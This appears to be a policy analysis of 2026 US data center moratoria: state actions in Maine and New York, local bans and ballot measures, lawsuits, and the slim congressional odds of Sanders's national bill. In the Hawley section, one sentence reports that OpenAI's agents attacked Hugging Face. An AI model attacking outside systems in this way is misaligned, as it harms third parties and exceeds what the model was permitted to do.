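Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if lawmakers had exempted Jay, which they had refused to do. Democratic legislators had backed the bill almost unanimously, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The legislature sustained the veto the following week, so the moratorium did not take effect. Mills then created an advisory council by executive order to study data centers, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

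Maine had only nine data centers at the time, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. A freeze would have been mostly preventive, and its clearest immediate harm would have been to a town that badly wanted the investment.

### New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on 4 June. The Responsible Data Center Development Act would put a one-year stop on new state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for them and set labor standards for construction. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Her office called the bill complex and said it needed more work.

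On 14 July Hochul instead signed Executive Order 62, which took effect immediately. It covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more, counting facilities on adjoining sites together. It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm advises developers to consider whether they could shrink a project below 50 megawatts. The order allows a 49-megawatt data center that the legislature's bill would have stopped.

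Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for discretionary environmental permits to build or expand large data centers. Officials can refuse a discretionary permit on their own judgment. Applications that the department had declared complete by 14 July can proceed, as can projects that need only routine approvals, which officials must grant to anyone who meets the requirements. Towns can keep issuing zoning approvals and building permits.

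*New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) explains that the pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits its final study of the environmental effects of data centers. The order gives the department 12 months, but the pause continues if the study is late. One year is therefore a target, although most coverage describes the order as a one-year moratorium.

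Other agencies have work to do in the meantime. The state's economic development agency had 60 days to publish a framework for what developers should offer their host communities, such as local hiring and money for schools or child care. Regulators must consider making data centers pay in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool that would cover the cost of equipment left without a customer. The environmental department has a year to report on whether its water withdrawal rules need to change.

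The order could affect a lot of construction. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers were waiting to connect to New York's grid, over 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. Developers often request connections they never use, so they would probably have built much less. One of the largest projects is a $19.4 billion data center in Genesee County, in western New York. A Hochul staffer said the order would affect projects like it if they still needed discretionary permits (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026)).

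After the order came out, WilmerHale reviewed legal challenges to moratoria and listed none against New York's. The order's limits may help protect it, because developers with completed applications have lost nothing and the rest can expect a decision eventually. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that supporters rallied on 2 December for the legislature's bill, which was still unsigned.

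Two other states took related steps. In June Arizona's governor signed a three-year moratorium on new sales tax breaks for data centers, which makes building data centers there more expensive but doesn't forbid it. In August Texas's governor announced a pause in approving new data centers until the state had audited their connections to its grid. A month later, Adhikari still counted New York as the only state with a moratorium.

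### How many local moratoria are there?

Nobody keeps an official list, and unofficial counts vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local data center moratoria in a report on 29 July, according to S&P Global. In August the National League of Cities found that at least 76 local governments had tried to adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban, and most had succeeded (Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026)). The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* counts more than 300 bans and moratoria combined.

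Counts from April differ just as much. Deseret News (2026) cited a tracker that listed 69 places with active moratoria, most lasting six to twelve months, and four with permanent bans. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) listed 222 local moratoria, 148 of them in force, but its count included halts on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining.

The most detailed later count comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors the public meetings of more than 9,000 cities and counties. GatherGov's Adhikari reported on 10 September that 270 of these cities and counties had adopted a data center moratorium since January and 25 more had extended one. Another 120 had formally introduced a moratorium, and 232 had asked staff or lawyers to look into one. Georgia had the most places taking formal steps, with 45, followed by North Carolina and Florida.

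GatherGov reads far more local records than anyone could by compiling news reports, so its figure should be higher. But it used an AI model to sort the meetings, and its four categories add up to 647 places although it gives a total of 632. It also sells early warnings to developers, who have more reason to buy them if moratoria seem widespread. I would trust the trend more than the exact number. Mentions of data center moratoria in local meetings rose from almost none in mid-2025 to more than 800 a month by the summer of 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in early August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

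State legislatures have proposed many moratoria but enacted few. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that at least 15 states had considered one by late July. A bill in Georgia would have stopped local governments from permitting data centers of any size until December 2028. Neither that bill nor Maryland's had advanced past introduction by 8 June, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

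### The ballot measures of November 2026

After Mills's veto, opponents of data centers increasingly turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. They had already had some success. In April voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over tax incentives for large projects. In June voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently, with 88% in favor. The city council had put the ban on the ballot partly to make it harder to challenge in court, and only another public vote can undo it.

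On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, and five other places, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory. Most of the places voting were small or rural, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*.

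The industry's only win was a modest one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project. The vote was 325 to 105, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). The measure was not a moratorium, and it would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already developing there, on 320 acres that the city had rezoned in 2025. Harwood's mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centers. The residents who had proposed it blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

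Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, counted 47 measures on data centers in 2026 up to 13 November, 46 of which limited them (McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). It listed four more for December, including one that would pause data centers in Hollis, Maine, for 180 days. The town's board had lowered the measure's size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house, including access roads and parking lots.

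### Moratoria in court

A local government has only the powers its state gives it, and some moratoria went beyond them. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt one. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. The developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, WilmerHale reports. Olive Branch, Mississippi, also dropped its moratorium almost as soon as a developer sued.

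In Imperial County, California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data center challenged an emergency moratorium. California allows emergency moratoria only when there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer argued that local opposition alone was not such a threat. At a hearing on 28 July, the judge pressed the county to explain what irreparable harm it was preventing. Adhikari says a court reportedly struck the moratorium down.

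ECO TIP West says it had spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, relying on a county permit that confirmed it could build there. It argues that the permit gave it a legal right to continue despite a later moratorium. Many places avoid such claims by exempting approved projects, as Denver did, but that also limits what a moratorium can stop.

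### What happened to the projects

Moratoria have delayed data centers. In Clay County, Florida, the planning commission confirmed that officials could not approve pending applications during the county's moratorium. Adhikari puts the usual delay at 6 to 18 months. Other places had no projects to delay, such as Escondido, California, which adopted a 45-day moratorium with no applications pending.

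Cancellations are harder to attribute to moratoria. Adhikari cites a Yahoo Finance report from June that opponents had blocked more than 75 projects worth $130 billion, but opponents can block a project without a moratorium. In Monterey Park, the developer withdrew after months of protest over diesel generators, noise and utility costs, before residents voted on the ban. Even where there is a moratorium, a developer might have dropped its project anyway because it couldn't get power or customers.

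A city's ban also can't stop data centers outside its limits. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers. It had no proposals inside its limits but at least two just outside them in Hays County. If those data centers go ahead, San Marcos residents could still face the strain on water and power that led the council to act.

However, neighbors often copy one another. GatherGov found local officials or residents in 88 places citing another place's moratorium as a model or a reason to act. Florida went from almost no discussion of moratoria to 37 places taking formal steps within months, many of them in adjoining counties. A developer who loses a site there may find the next county closed too.

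### Rules written during the pause

Most local moratoria are meant to give governments time to write rules, and some governments have written them quickly. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse once it had passed regulations for data centers. Larimer County, Colorado, stopped taking applications in January, when its land use code did not define data centers. It gave its staff until 25 August to write a definition and the accompanying rules (Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*).

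Logan County, also in Colorado, lifted its moratorium in February after adopting rules for data centers, battery storage and large solar farms. Officials then expected a proposal for a data center worth as much as $15 billion, on land now used mainly to grow winter wheat, according to Big Pivots' *What triggered Denver's moratorium?* (2026). The moratorium may have helped that project, because a developer who knows the rules takes less risk. That would be a success for people who support a halt to get better-run data centers, but not for those who want fewer of them.

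Other places keep extending their moratoria. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium to March 2027 and won't lift it until it has reviewed a study. Adhikari notes that more extensions now appear on consent agendas, the lists of routine items that councils pass without debate. A moratorium that councils keep renewing this way is close to a ban. By September, GatherGov had found 25 places that had extended moratoria in 2026, five that had repealed them and three that had let them expire. Most of the 270 moratoria adopted since January were still too new to judge, because the most common first term is 12 months.

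### Electric bills, and the case of Dublin

Most data centers stopped in 2026 would not have opened until 2028 or later, and one county's moratorium makes little difference to bills in a market as large as PJM's. New York is a better place to look for an effect, because its grid operator serves only that state.

Dublin has had a much longer halt. Around the end of 2021, Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped offering connections to new data centers in the Dublin area, where it was running short of capacity, and it expected the halt to last until 2028. But data centers with existing contracts kept using more of the power they had reserved. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to official statistics. Some developers looked to the gas network to generate their own power.

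In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator adopted rules that require new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand. Ireland did use the halt to write rules, but that took about four years. The halt probably kept electricity use from rising faster, though nobody can know how much companies would have built in Dublin without it. A U.S. halt that spared projects already under way would probably take similarly long to slow growth in demand.

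### How a national halt would differ

| Halt | What it stops | Projects already under way | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | New data center proposals | Continue if approved or under construction | After up to a year, or when the city adopts rules |
| Maine, vetoed | State and local permits, 20 MW or more | No exemption for Jay | 1 November 2027 |
| New York order | Discretionary state environmental permits, 50 MW or more | Continue if the application was complete | When the state finishes its study, due within a year |
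| Sanders's bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Stop | When Congress passes a law ending it |

A developer stopped in Denver can build elsewhere in Colorado, and one stopped in New York can try Pennsylvania. Under a national moratorium, developers would have to go abroad, which is slower, and the bill's export ban would make it harder still. So a national moratorium could reduce the total number of data centers even if local ones turn out to have had no effect on it.

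Local experience is also a poor guide to the cost of Sanders's bill, because few local governments have tried to stop a large data center halfway through construction. Maine's moratorium failed because of a project in Jay that was only at the permit stage.

Only some of the arguments in these lawsuits would apply to a federal moratorium. Hill County lost its moratorium because of a limit in Texas law that doesn't apply to Congress. ECO TIP West complained that it had spent money because the government had said it could build, and the owners of half-built data centers would make a similar argument against a federal halt.

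The local record raises the most doubt about whether Congress would use a moratorium well. A county can write noise limits and rules on water use in six months, because it knows what it wants to regulate and has the power to do it. Congress would have to agree on AI safety, job losses and how to share the industry's wealth. New York gave named agencies specific tasks with deadlines of 60 days to a year. Sanders's bill sets out what new laws must achieve but doesn't assign anyone to draft them or set a deadline.

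## Who supports a national moratorium, who opposes it, and can it pass?

Sanders's bill has almost no chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president. Support for a national halt grew a lot during 2026, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But by then only 21 of the 435 House members had sponsored or cosponsored the bill, and the party's leaders had not endorsed it. Even if every Democrat voted for it, it would probably need some Republican votes to pass the Senate and dozens more to override a veto.

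### The first reactions

Sanders had little support at first. In January, News Controller reported that two progressive House Democrats backed him. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan said she fully supported a national moratorium, and Ilhan Omar of Minnesota said it "would be a good idea". Mark Pocan of Wisconsin said Sanders was "pointing out the right problems" but that a Republican Congress would never pass a moratorium.

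Other Democrats shared Sanders's concerns without backing a moratorium. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote that he didn't want one, but that Sanders was right that "we are sleepwalking past risks which alarm even the optimists". Ocasio-Cortez complained that data centers were "uncontrollably jacking up people's energy costs", but she had not yet decided whether to support a moratorium.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and one of the AI industry's harshest critics in Congress, said that if companies wanted to build and local people wanted to give them permits, "that's up to local voters". David Sacks, the White House adviser, similarly complained that Sanders would block data centers "even if states want them". He also said a halt would hand the AI race to China.

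Letting local voters decide is reasonable for issues like noise or farmland, which mostly affect the people nearby. It works less well for electric bills, which depend partly on what other states build. Hawley later dropped the idea that local voters should decide.

### The bill and the industry's answer

Ocasio-Cortez, previously undecided, had joined Sanders by the time he introduced his bill on 25 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* called the legislation "all but certain to fail" but described it as a sign of hardening positions before the midterm elections. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch recalled that people had mostly dismissed his group's call for a halt the previous October. He thought the industry's heavy election spending showed that the companies knew they were losing ground.

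Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's reasons only partly overlapped with Sanders's. When she introduced the House version in June, her office quoted her on immigration agents using AI to surveil Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and electric bills. She blamed all of this on the lack of federal AI laws. Food & Water Watch's *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, a form letter for supporters to send to their representatives, does not mention AI's effects on jobs.

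This mix of reasons helps the bill attract supporters but could divide them if Congress ever negotiated over it. Someone who backs a halt because of electricity costs may be satisfied with a good law on those costs, while Sanders would still want laws on jobs and AI safety.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for companies that own and use data centers, opposed the bill before its sponsors announced it. It said a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Cy McNeill, who runs the coalition's federal lobbying, told the Inquirer that a halt "risks rationing access to digital services" and would make the country less competitive. He also said the industry was committed to working with communities.

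The coalition's best argument is that a moratorium would lead to rationing of computing power. Existing data centers would keep running, so current services would continue. But demand for computing power is growing fast, and the bill would also block many new data centers for ordinary cloud services. After a year or two, a hospital that needed more storage might have to pay much more for it. Sanders could answer most of this objection by narrowing the bill to sites used mainly for AI, but AI computing would still become scarcer, which is how the bill is supposed to slow AI down.

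Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who supports tighter AI rules, warned that companies that block moderate rules may end up facing a moratorium. He runs Public First Action, which has received $20 million from Anthropic. The White House was then promoting a plan with light federal regulation and a ban on state AI rules. Carson told the Inquirer that if the companies don't get that plan, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

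### Pallone's endorsement

The most important new supporter was Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles energy and much of technology policy. On 24 June, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill, the committee met to vote on modest measures to protect ratepayers. Pallone opened by saying that Congress should "take this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium". Siegel (2026) noted in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* that Pallone became the most powerful Democrat with authority over energy and the environment to support one.

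Pallone's endorsement surprised his own party, and few others followed. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) described the idea a week later as still "radioactive". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not discussed it with Pallone and added, "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

In late July, Pallone said that if Democrats won the House and he became chairman, he would start with "federal guardrails", meaning rules on pollution, where data centers can go and who pays for their electricity (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). If Congress could not agree on those, he said, the possibility of a moratorium was "certainly real".

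Pallone's plan reverses Sanders's sequence, because construction would continue while Congress wrote the laws. Pallone compared it with New York's pause and said he and Governor Hochul were "kind of both saying the same thing". But the two approaches differ greatly for developers, because a delay in writing the rules costs them money under Hochul's, while Pallone's lets them keep building.

Pallone's threat also has a weakness, because a Congress that can't pass pollution and siting rules is very unlikely to pass a complete halt. The threat could still influence companies that worry about a future Congress or about what states will do in the meantime.

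He had strong local reasons for his position. Half a dozen towns in his central New Jersey district had recently adopted moratoria or rejected large projects. Over four months, his staff had met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about energy use, environmental effects and their dealings with communities. Those talks will probably shape his guardrails more than Sanders's bill.

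Kathy Castor of Florida, another senior Democrat on the committee, said she understood the pressure on Pallone but didn't support a moratorium. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she told Siegel. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, told a meeting of union leaders on 14 July that data centers must pay their fair share, but that Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" The audience matters because construction unions are among the data center industry's most useful allies in the Democratic Party.

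### Who signed the bill

The House bill's nine original cosponsors included Tlaib but not Omar or Pocan. Five more had joined by the end of August, including Maxine Waters of California. On 5 November, Congress's website listed 20 cosponsors in the House and none in the Senate.

The cosponsors are not all from the party's left. Terri Sewell of Alabama is a moderate. Her office's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) cites the "enormous demands" that data centers make on water and other public resources, including in her district. Shomari Figures, Alabama's only other Democrat in the House, is also a cosponsor.

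Cosponsor counts understate support somewhat, because members can vote for a bill without cosponsoring it. Pallone, for example, had endorsed a moratorium but was not among the first 14 cosponsors. But members who strongly support a bill usually want credit for it. The bill had 20 cosponsors after more than four months, even though data centers were a major campaign issue, so most Democrats were probably avoiding taking a position.

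The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it, and nothing more had happened to it by the end of August. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, because of its ban on exporting AI hardware, to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could simplify their bill's path by dropping the ban, but that is the part that would do the most to keep construction from moving abroad.

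### Candidates go further than Congress

*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that industry advocates worried in July that New York's pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere. In August, Democratic Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia visited the site of a planned OpenAI data center, met with residents and called for a statewide moratorium. He would lift it only for projects that don't raise water or electric bills, don't pollute, and don't involve secret agreements or special deals for developers.

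Possible presidential candidates were more careful. That month, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they backed a data center moratorium and whether they agreed with Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines people can't control. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed support for a pause on data centers, and Khanna wanted it in only three states.

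Several of the others tried to sound tough without endorsing a halt. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said there should be no data centers in communities that don't want them. Illinois governor JB Pritzker and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro had both courted the industry, but Pritzker had since revoked data centers' tax breaks, and Shapiro's administration was criticizing "irresponsible" projects.

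Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called this caution "a big strategic error". He asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance became the first major presidential candidate other than Ocasio-Cortez to back a moratorium. Nothing suggests that Vance plans to, but some Republicans running in 2026 had already backed similar measures. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Stacy Garrity, its candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted a pause. In Ohio, Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor, proposed a "conditional moratorium".

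Most of these candidates were talking about their own states. A governor can promise a state pause without explaining what it would do to the country's AI industry, and people can support one without agreeing with Sanders about AI itself.

### What voters want

Axios cited a Fox News poll from the summer in which 70% of voters opposed building an AI data center in their community. In a Pew survey earlier in the year, Americans expressed negative views of data centers' effects on the environment, energy costs and the quality of life of people nearby, but were more positive about the economic effects.

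These results don't measure how many people want a national halt. Someone who would hate to live next to a data center may accept one in a distant industrial park. People often feel the same way about prisons, landfills and power plants, but few of them want the country to stop building those. Others may not mind a data center nearby but want to slow AI down because they fear for their jobs.

After the elections, Sanders wrote on X that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium, adding "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver," according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He could be right about the majority, but neither the Fox News poll nor the local ballot measures can show it. Almost all of those measures were about the voters' own town or county.

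The results of a poll on a national halt would also depend heavily on its wording. Many people take "moratorium" to mean a short pause, but Sanders's bill has no end date. A fair question would mention how long the halt might last and whether it would stop construction already under way. A voter who supports a one-year pause might not support leaving an unfinished campus in Abilene idle for five years.

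### How much the elections prove

Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November, their largest majority since 1990, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also took the Senate.

A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites this as a sign of voters' concern. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans were more likely to support fast construction and they lost seats everywhere that year, so almost any typically Republican position would have been correlated with losing. A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts who took different positions on data centers.

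The Republicans who supported a moratorium still lost. Rogers lost in Michigan, and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas to Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Abbott had paused approvals of new data centers during the campaign, saying that "Texans must come first". Hinojosa had promised to "end data center madness" with an immediate moratorium. Her campaign called Abbott's pause "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it right after the election. Texas had lifted the pause by late November, as Hawking (2026) reported in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

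Hinojosa's victory is the best electoral evidence that a candidate can support a statewide halt and win, even in Texas, which has benefited greatly from data centers. It doesn't show that the halt won her the election, since voters had many other reasons to choose a Democrat that year. Her plan was much more limited than Sanders's. She wanted the moratorium to last until the legislature could pass "real protections", and the legislature is due to meet in January, just before she takes office.

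### Hawley changes his mind

On 11 November Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. The call was one of five items in a post telling Senate Republicans what to do in their last six weeks in the majority. The others included defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson told Merino that the halt should last until Congress guarantees that data centers won't raise people's rates (*In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, 2026).

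Hawley had been moving in this direction all year. In February he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would make large data centers supply their own power. In September he proposed ending special tax breaks for technology companies that build in low-income areas. He was also alarmed by AI itself and opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

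Hawley's moratorium would be much easier to end than Sanders's. Congress could satisfy Hawley with a single law on electric bills, but that would meet just one of the eight requirements in Sanders's bill. If the two senators worked together on a halt, they would have to decide which requirements must be met to end it.

Several other politicians have called for something they describe as a moratorium or a pause, but their proposals differ a lot.

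| Who | What would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Building and upgrading AI data centers nationwide | Laws on AI safety, workers and communities, plus an express repeal |
| Hawley | Data center construction nationwide | A law guaranteeing no rate increases |
| Pallone | Data center construction nationwide, but only if guardrails fail | Federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs |
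| Warnock | Data center construction in Georgia | Meeting his conditions, project by project |
| Hinojosa | Data center construction in Texas | New protections from the state legislature |

Other senators Newsweek named as possible allies for Hawley have not gone as far as he has. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoria, because "people in Kansas are on fire". Blumenthal had not publicly called for a complete halt. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, wanted data centers to pay their own way. Matt Hasan, an economist Newsweek interviewed, warned against confusing a coalition that demands accountability with "one prepared to halt construction nationally". The table and the list of senators suggest he is right. There may be a bipartisan Senate majority for making data centers pay for their power, but only Sanders and Hawley have clearly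 called for a national halt.

### After the elections

On 17 November, House Democrats and members-elect held a press conference outside the Capitol, hosted by Food & Water Watch, to demand that Congress pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, said it was time for Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand a nationwide halt. Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centers were straining the grid and driving up costs when energy prices were already very high in places like her state.

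McGovern and Pingree could both help the bill in the new Congress. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) notes that McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which decides how most major bills reach the floor. Pingree is in line to lead the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. But the Rules Committee normally does what the majority's leaders want, so McGovern can't do much without Jeffries's support.

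Two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium. Hamawy won't add to its support, because he is replacing Bonnie Watson Coleman, an original cosponsor who chose not to run again. Another original cosponsor, Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois, is also leaving Congress.

Republicans still controlled the House until January, and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, remained "firmly opposed" to a halt, *Daily on Energy* reported the day after the press conference (Patteson and Merino, 2026). *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) describes his district as one of the places where people are fighting hardest over data centers. Guthrie had spent the year promoting bills to make data centers pay for their electricity and water, which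 would give Republicans something to offer angry voters without stopping construction.

By early December, the argument was mostly about the next Congress. Lansing, a writer sympathetic to moratoria, predicted in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) that the new Congress "will very likely debate a national moratorium". That seems right, but a debate wouldn't mean a moratorium will pass, since Congress never passes many of the bills it debates.

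### Counting the votes

The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in early January 2027, as all unfinished bills do. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have to reintroduce it and collect cosponsors again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose a similar bill but that it was "unclear how much steam it will gain".

The table shows how many votes a national moratorium would need in the new Congress if every member voted. Democrats have at least 259 House seats. Vice President Vance breaks ties in the Senate, so Democrats need at least 51 seats to control it, including independents such as Sanders who caucus with them.

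| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | Up to 9 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 of 100 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | Up to 16 |

The House could conceivably pass the bill, since Democrats could lose 41 of their own members and still have enough votes. But they would need nearly 200 supporters in addition to the 21 who had signed it by November. Members from districts with strong construction unions or growing data center industries would have good reasons to refuse, and Jeffries would have little reason to make them vote on a bill that couldn't become law. Supporters could get around him with a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor, but that takes 218 signatures, as many as the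 votes needed to pass the bill.

The Senate would be harder. A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate on it. With 51 seats, Democrats would need nine Republicans to end debate, and so far Hawley is the only one who might join them. A simple majority could abolish the filibuster, but some Democrats would object, and Trump could still veto the bill.

Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium. In September he said that communities that don't want data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Davidson, 2026, *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*). An override would then need every Democrat, about one in six House Republicans and perhaps a third of Senate Republicans. Each Democrat who voted no would mean one more Republican was needed. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten vetoes in his first term, on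 the annual defense bill, which has broad support in both parties.

A law like Sanders's could not realistically pass until 2029, after the next president takes office. Even then, it would need the president's support and probably 60 votes in the Senate. The presidential candidates' reluctance in August therefore matters more to the bill's long-term chances than the number of cosponsors does.

### What might pass before then

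Congress came close to passing a much weaker law in 2026. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required states to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the electrical equipment they need. Guthrie's committee approved it unanimously in July, and the House then passed it overwhelmingly, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Trump said he would sign it, but Senate Democrats blocked it after Schumer called it "toothless".

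Schumer had a point, because a state could consider the standard and then reject it. Many states were already adopting stronger rules of their own. But as a result, Congress went into the elections without passing even the one data center bill that both parties had supported in the House. Democrats were betting they could get a stronger law later, and with their new majorities they may be able to, though they would still need Trump's signature.

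Edwards describes two stronger bills that Democrats have supported. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would bar new data centers of 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the grid. Because the gas turbines they could use instead are scarce, this could stop or delay many projects for years, even though the bill isn't called a moratorium. The GRID Act has a Republican sponsor and fits Trump's demand that technology companies pay their own way. But a company that could get its own power could still build as much as it liked, so the act would do much more to protect electric bills than to slow AI.

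Democrats could also try to attach a narrower halt to a spending bill that Trump needs to sign. For example, Pingree's subcommittee could try to bar the Interior Department from spending money on permits for data centers on federal land. Such a ban would normally last only as long as the spending bill, usually a year, and it wouldn't cover most data centers, which are on private land. It would still give supporters a vote on something smaller than Sanders's bill, which would show how many Democrats are willing to stop any construction at all.
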